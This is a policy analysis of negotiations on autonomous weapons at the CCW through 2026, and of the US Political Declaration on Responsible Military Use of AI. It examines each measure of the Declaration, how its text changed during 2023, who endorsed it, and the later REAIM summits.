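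European governments agree on the need for human control but not on how strictly to define it. Germany and France back the two-tier approach, and in September 2025 they joined 37 other states in calling the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Mako's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (May 2026). Britain did not join them, and its position is closest to Washington's because it prefers "context-appropriate" human involvement to a fixed threshold. But it also says that this involvement must result in meaningful human control and that it will not develop weapons without such control, a commitment the Directive does not contain.

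### From the expert group's report to the Review Conference

According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the GGE had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that its chair kept revising. The version that Perrin and Zamani quoted covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* had provisional agreement on weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target, which is narrower because a weapon must do all three.

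Pressure for a treaty was growing. In November 2025, Mako reports, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for the group to complete its work. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, supported negotiating a binding instrument. Supporting negotiations did not commit these states to any one definition of human control.

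The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory committee the following week. He listed a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. An automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the reactions.

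The United States, which had refused "human control" in March, now praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as "critical advances". It had conceded on wording, but probably gave up little of substance. The phrase attaches "human" to judgment and leaves open who or what exercises control. Italy's delegate said that control could be direct or indirect, which would allow decisions made before launch to count as control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the phrase created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control.

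Human Rights Watch reports that several states, including the United States and Russia, also insisted on cuts. The final text no longer refers to ethics, to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Mako and Al-Thani had recommended explainability as one of the safeguards for the US standard. The idea partly survived, since the chair said the risk measures were based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the text to be the basis for a treaty.

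The Articles of War post "How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons" defends the report's value, even if it adds little to existing law, apparently because it gained time, judging by its title. Time could help with some open questions. US delegates said the group still had to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs another review. They also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law, and Russia has said it would not object to exchanges about legal reviews. But militaries will keep developing the weapons while diplomats study them, so the delay does more harm each year.

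On 21 November, the CCW's Review Conference told the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left its legal status for later. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Under the convention's consensus rule a single state can block a decision, and opposition from countries including the United States and Russia stopped the plan, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

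Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of bargaining. Around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He blames both countries in his headline and says both had cut down earlier drafts, but he reports only Russia's objections from those final hours.

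Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for meaningful human control. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Associated Press that the glass was half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The outcome mostly favored the United States. Its delegates had asked in September for a mandate of several years and more time for technical work, and they got two years without accepting a binding standard.

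Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Perrin and Zamani had already pointed to the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which many states joined but some major powers did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for its members and put pressure on their allies. It would not bind the United States unless the United States joined, so US forces would still follow the Directive's human-judgment rule, or any rule that replaces it in the Pentagon's pending update.

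## The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The United States promoted a voluntary text of its own while it was resisting a treaty in Geneva. The State Department launched the Political Declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Steene and Jenks print the revised text and comment on each paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (November 2023).

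Steene and Jenks say they want "to promote the Declaration" and prompt further discussion. Steene, but not Jenks, helped develop the text. They object to none of the ten measures, so the post is of limited use as an assessment.

The measures apply to "military AI capabilities", a term that Steene and Jenks insist means more than AI weapons. It also covers software that helps commanders make decisions, combines intelligence, runs the payroll or selects officers for promotion. This breadth is the Declaration's main advantage over the Directive, because it clearly includes programs that only recommend targets. It also helps explain why the word "appropriate" appears so often, since a rule that applies to both missiles and payroll systems can't be very specific.

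### Law and oversight

Paragraph A asks states to ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the measures. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that endorsing the Declaration involves practical work.

Paragraph B calls for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep the use of military AI lawful. According to the commentary, legal reviews are only one example, and training in the law of armed conflict or a system for reporting violations could also count. A state could therefore endorse the Declaration without a working system of legal review, which many NATO members apparently lack. The paragraph also asks states to consider using AI to protect civilians better than the law requires.

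Under paragraph C, senior officials should oversee the "development and deployment" of AI with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks give the Directive's senior review as an example of this oversight. They point out that the paragraph leaves out use, which they say paragraphs B, E and G cover. None of those three requires a senior official to be involved, so a defence ministry could satisfy paragraph C by approving a target-recommending program once, even if no senior official ever looked at how operators used it.

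The example is also narrower than paragraph C, because the Directive's senior review covers only some autonomous weapons, while paragraph C covers every high-consequence application, including software that isn't a weapon. Following the Directive would not be enough to meet paragraph C, and the commentary does not explain how the Pentagon oversees the other applications.

### People and training

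Paragraph E calls for "relevant personnel" to exercise appropriate care. According to the commentary, their duties differ because different people develop, deploy and use a system. For developers, it cites the Pentagon's 2022 strategy on responsible AI, which describes care as considering risks from the start of a project and reducing them, while still developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". That definition allows officials to give up some care for speed.

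Paragraph G calls for training so that people who use military AI, or approve its use, understand it well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Steene and Jenks are confident that this understanding will reduce the bias. Training probably helps, but it would not give operators more time for each decision, and too little time was part of the problem reported from Gaza.

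### Design and testing

Under paragraph D, states should minimise "unintended bias". The commentary defends "minimise" because nobody can eliminate such bias entirely, and "unintended" because some bias is deliberate. An army short of air defence officers or linguists, for example, might want its promotion software to favour them. This is reasonable for promotions, but the word "unintended" also excludes deliberate discrimination. If a government built surveillance software to single out an ethnic minority, the bias would be intended and paragraph D would not apply, so any objection would have to rest on the law, through paragraph B.

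Paragraph F says that a state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to understand and audit how developers built a system. Steene and Jenks state that the paragraph is not meant to give anyone outside that state's defence establishment the same access. Journalists and victims of a strike therefore gain nothing from it, but an ally buying a jet such as Fury might gain a little. The United States would not have to give the ally access to the software. However, an ally that has endorsed the Declaration should want its own staff to be able to audit the jet, and it could use that as an argument in negotiations.

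Paragraph H calls for "explicit, well-defined uses". The commentary argues that a system is more likely to do something its makers did not intend when its use is defined more vaguely. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said that defining a use sounds basic but is easy to get wrong. In Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), she gave the example of lawyers who were fined after ChatGPT invented cases for their briefs.

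Paragraph H is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, because one model can translate documents, plan operations and analyse targets. In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which is compatible with paragraph H only if the department then defines each use itself.

Defined uses also make testing easier. Under paragraph I, states should test a system throughout its life, and more rigorously if its failure would do more harm. If the system keeps learning after deployment, they should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features still work.

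### Safeguards against failure

Paragraph J calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks say the safeguards should be proportionate to the harm a failure could do. A drone that might mistake a tractor for a tank needs much stronger safeguards than payroll software, for which a routine check and a way to correct errors might be enough.

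The example given for paragraph J is a space rocket with an AI system that monitors its flight and destroys it if something goes wrong, because the system can react faster than people on the ground. This safeguard is autonomous, so paragraph J does not require that a person be able to intervene. Matching safeguards to harm is sensible, but each state decides how serious the harm would be, and there is no minimum safeguard, even for weapons.

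### Where the measures came from

Most of the measures were already Pentagon policy, and several resemble the department's five ethical principles for AI. Steene and Jenks trace paragraph D to the "equitable" principle and note that NATO has a very similar one. Paragraph F resembles the traceability principle, paragraphs H and I resemble reliability, and paragraph J resembles governability. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the Declaration as internationalising the Pentagon's and NATO's texts.

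Merel Ekelhof, then an exchange officer in the Pentagon's AI office, explained the principles in a November 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. One of the three misconceptions she tries to correct is that the principles are new or replace existing commitments. They build on the law of war, the Constitution and other US law. Another is that they slow the military down. Ekelhof argues that troops adopt AI faster when they have good reason to trust it. This is plausible, but she offers no cases as evidence. Her argument also did not settle the matter inside the Pentagon, since Hegseth treated delay as the greater danger in his 2026 memo.

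The last misconception is that one ethical review, one round of testing or one commander's final check can ensure responsible use. Ekelhof says no single review can do so, however comprehensive, because engineers, buyers, lawyers, testers and troops all make choices that affect the result. The department's 2022 strategy accordingly has six "tenets":

- governance that allows continuous oversight;
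- operators' justified trust in the technology;
- care throughout development and purchasing;
- checks that a system meets a real military need;
- cooperation at home and abroad;
- a trained workforce.

The Declaration takes the same approach, spreading duties across ten measures that Steene and Jenks say readers should consider as a whole. A weapon could therefore pass the senior review and still be used irresponsibly. Ekelhof's argument is sound, but a decisive review is no less important. When many offices share responsibility, each may assume another has dealt with a problem. The senior review at least identifies a few officials who can refuse approval.

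### What changed between February and November 2023

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve statements of the February version. The November version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures. The department dropped the statement on nuclear weapons, moved one on continued discussions into the closing commitments, and rewrote several others.

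| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keep human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | Absent |
| Appropriate care | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment |
| Switching systems off | Systems should have this ability | One example of a safeguard |
| Auditing | Does not specify who should be able to audit | The state's own defence personnel |
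| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to them | Absent |
| Automation bias | Absent | Training should reduce it |
| Protecting civilians | No measure on using AI for this | Consider using AI to improve it |

Steene and Jenks comment only on the November text and do not discuss these changes. This is the post's largest gap, since Steene was well placed to explain them.

The nuclear commitment was the most specific rule in the February version. According to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, some states were reluctant to endorse it because they thought it legitimised nuclear weapons, and the United States removed it to win broader support. The same idea appears in a 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), and the REAIM summit in Seoul included similar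 language in its 2024 Blueprint for Action. China refused to support the Blueprint mainly because of that language, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026). Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, urged the United States to do more to win agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

The passage on appropriate care, now paragraph E, no longer mentions human judgment. One possible reason is that states that prefer the term "human control" would have had to endorse the rival American phrase. Paragraph G still refers to judgment, but only as something that training should make possible. The Directive goes further and requires designers to build weapons that allow for it. The Declaration is therefore weaker than US policy on the point that states have argued about most, and endorsing it does not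 commit a state to the Directive's standard.

The November version also loosened the measure on deactivating military AI. Under the February version, states were supposed to design these systems so that they could deactivate them, but now they can choose another safeguard instead.

### Who endorsed it, and what the meetings produced

By late October 2023, no other state had publicly endorsed the February text. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the revised version. The total had reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The latest available count, from Palayer and Bruun, is 58 at the end of December 2024.

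Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea endorsed the Declaration, as did San Marino, which has less influence on military AI. Ukraine and Israel had joined by October 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). India did not endorse it, and neither did China and Russia, the main military rivals of the United States.

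Steene and Jenks wrote that endorsing states would start meeting early in 2024. They met on 19 and 20 March at the University of Maryland. According to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), 161 representatives of 60 countries took part, in person or online. Fourteen of the countries attended as observers. The agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's work, including an online toolkit for putting its AI principles into practice.

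The meeting set up three working groups, which divided nine of the measures among them. The United States and Bahrain led the work on defined uses, testing and safeguards. Canada and Portugal led on auditing, training and the exercise of care, and Austria led on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. The groups were supposed to exchange technical knowledge and good practice and to develop technical standards. The governments met in private, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much the groups achieved.

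Breaking Defense reported plans for a second full meeting in 2025, but Just Security reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed that year. The United States no longer leads the work it started, though it does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement.

### The United States at the summits since 2025

The new administration has also turned against similar efforts by others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. In the 2026 SIPRI yearbook chapter, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin list the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had supported the previous year's version, but when it voted against the new one in committee, it warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. In practice, the resolution provided for only three days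 of informal discussions in Geneva.

At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document. About 60 had endorsed the document at each of the previous two summits. The United States and China declined, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported. The document, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for legal reviews, testing for defined uses and audit trails. The United States had asked other countries to endorse much the same measures in 2023, so it probably declined more because it opposes international frameworks than because it objects to these measures.

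In June 2026 a senior State Department official told Nextgov that the administration was still talking to allies about AI, although it opposed setting up frameworks through international bodies (*US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

### A first step without a second

Critics objected to the Declaration from the start. The Arms Control Association called it "constructive but inadequate" in the title of its February 2023 statement. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons.

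There is little sign that the Declaration undermined efforts to negotiate a treaty. It includes a statement that it does not prejudice discussions elsewhere, and support for negotiating a treaty kept growing after 2023. Austria led one of the Declaration's working groups and still proposed negotiations on a binding protocol in 2026.

The objection that a voluntary text changes little is stronger. Endorsing states agree to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but the Declaration sets no deadline and nobody checks. Israel, for example, has endorsed the Declaration. Other endorsers can ask whether the software it uses to propose targets meets the measures on training and oversight, but the Declaration gives them no way to find out.

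Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". That was a fair description in 2023. The United States would not have joined a treaty, and a defence ministry with no AI policy could benefit from a ready list of measures and advice from more experienced countries. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said after the Maryland meeting that the aim was to build states' ability to meet the standards, so that the text would be more than a piece of paper.

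That case depended on the meetings continuing, and they stopped within about a year. Under the Declaration, the United States could simply stop organising the work. A treaty would not have guaranteed US interest either, but it would have bound the United States until it formally withdrew.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of the training and advice that states used to exchange under the Declaration. Middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain already run those summits, so the work would no longer depend on the United States. Those countries would still have to rebuild support, since the A Coruña document has 23 fewer endorsers than the Declaration.
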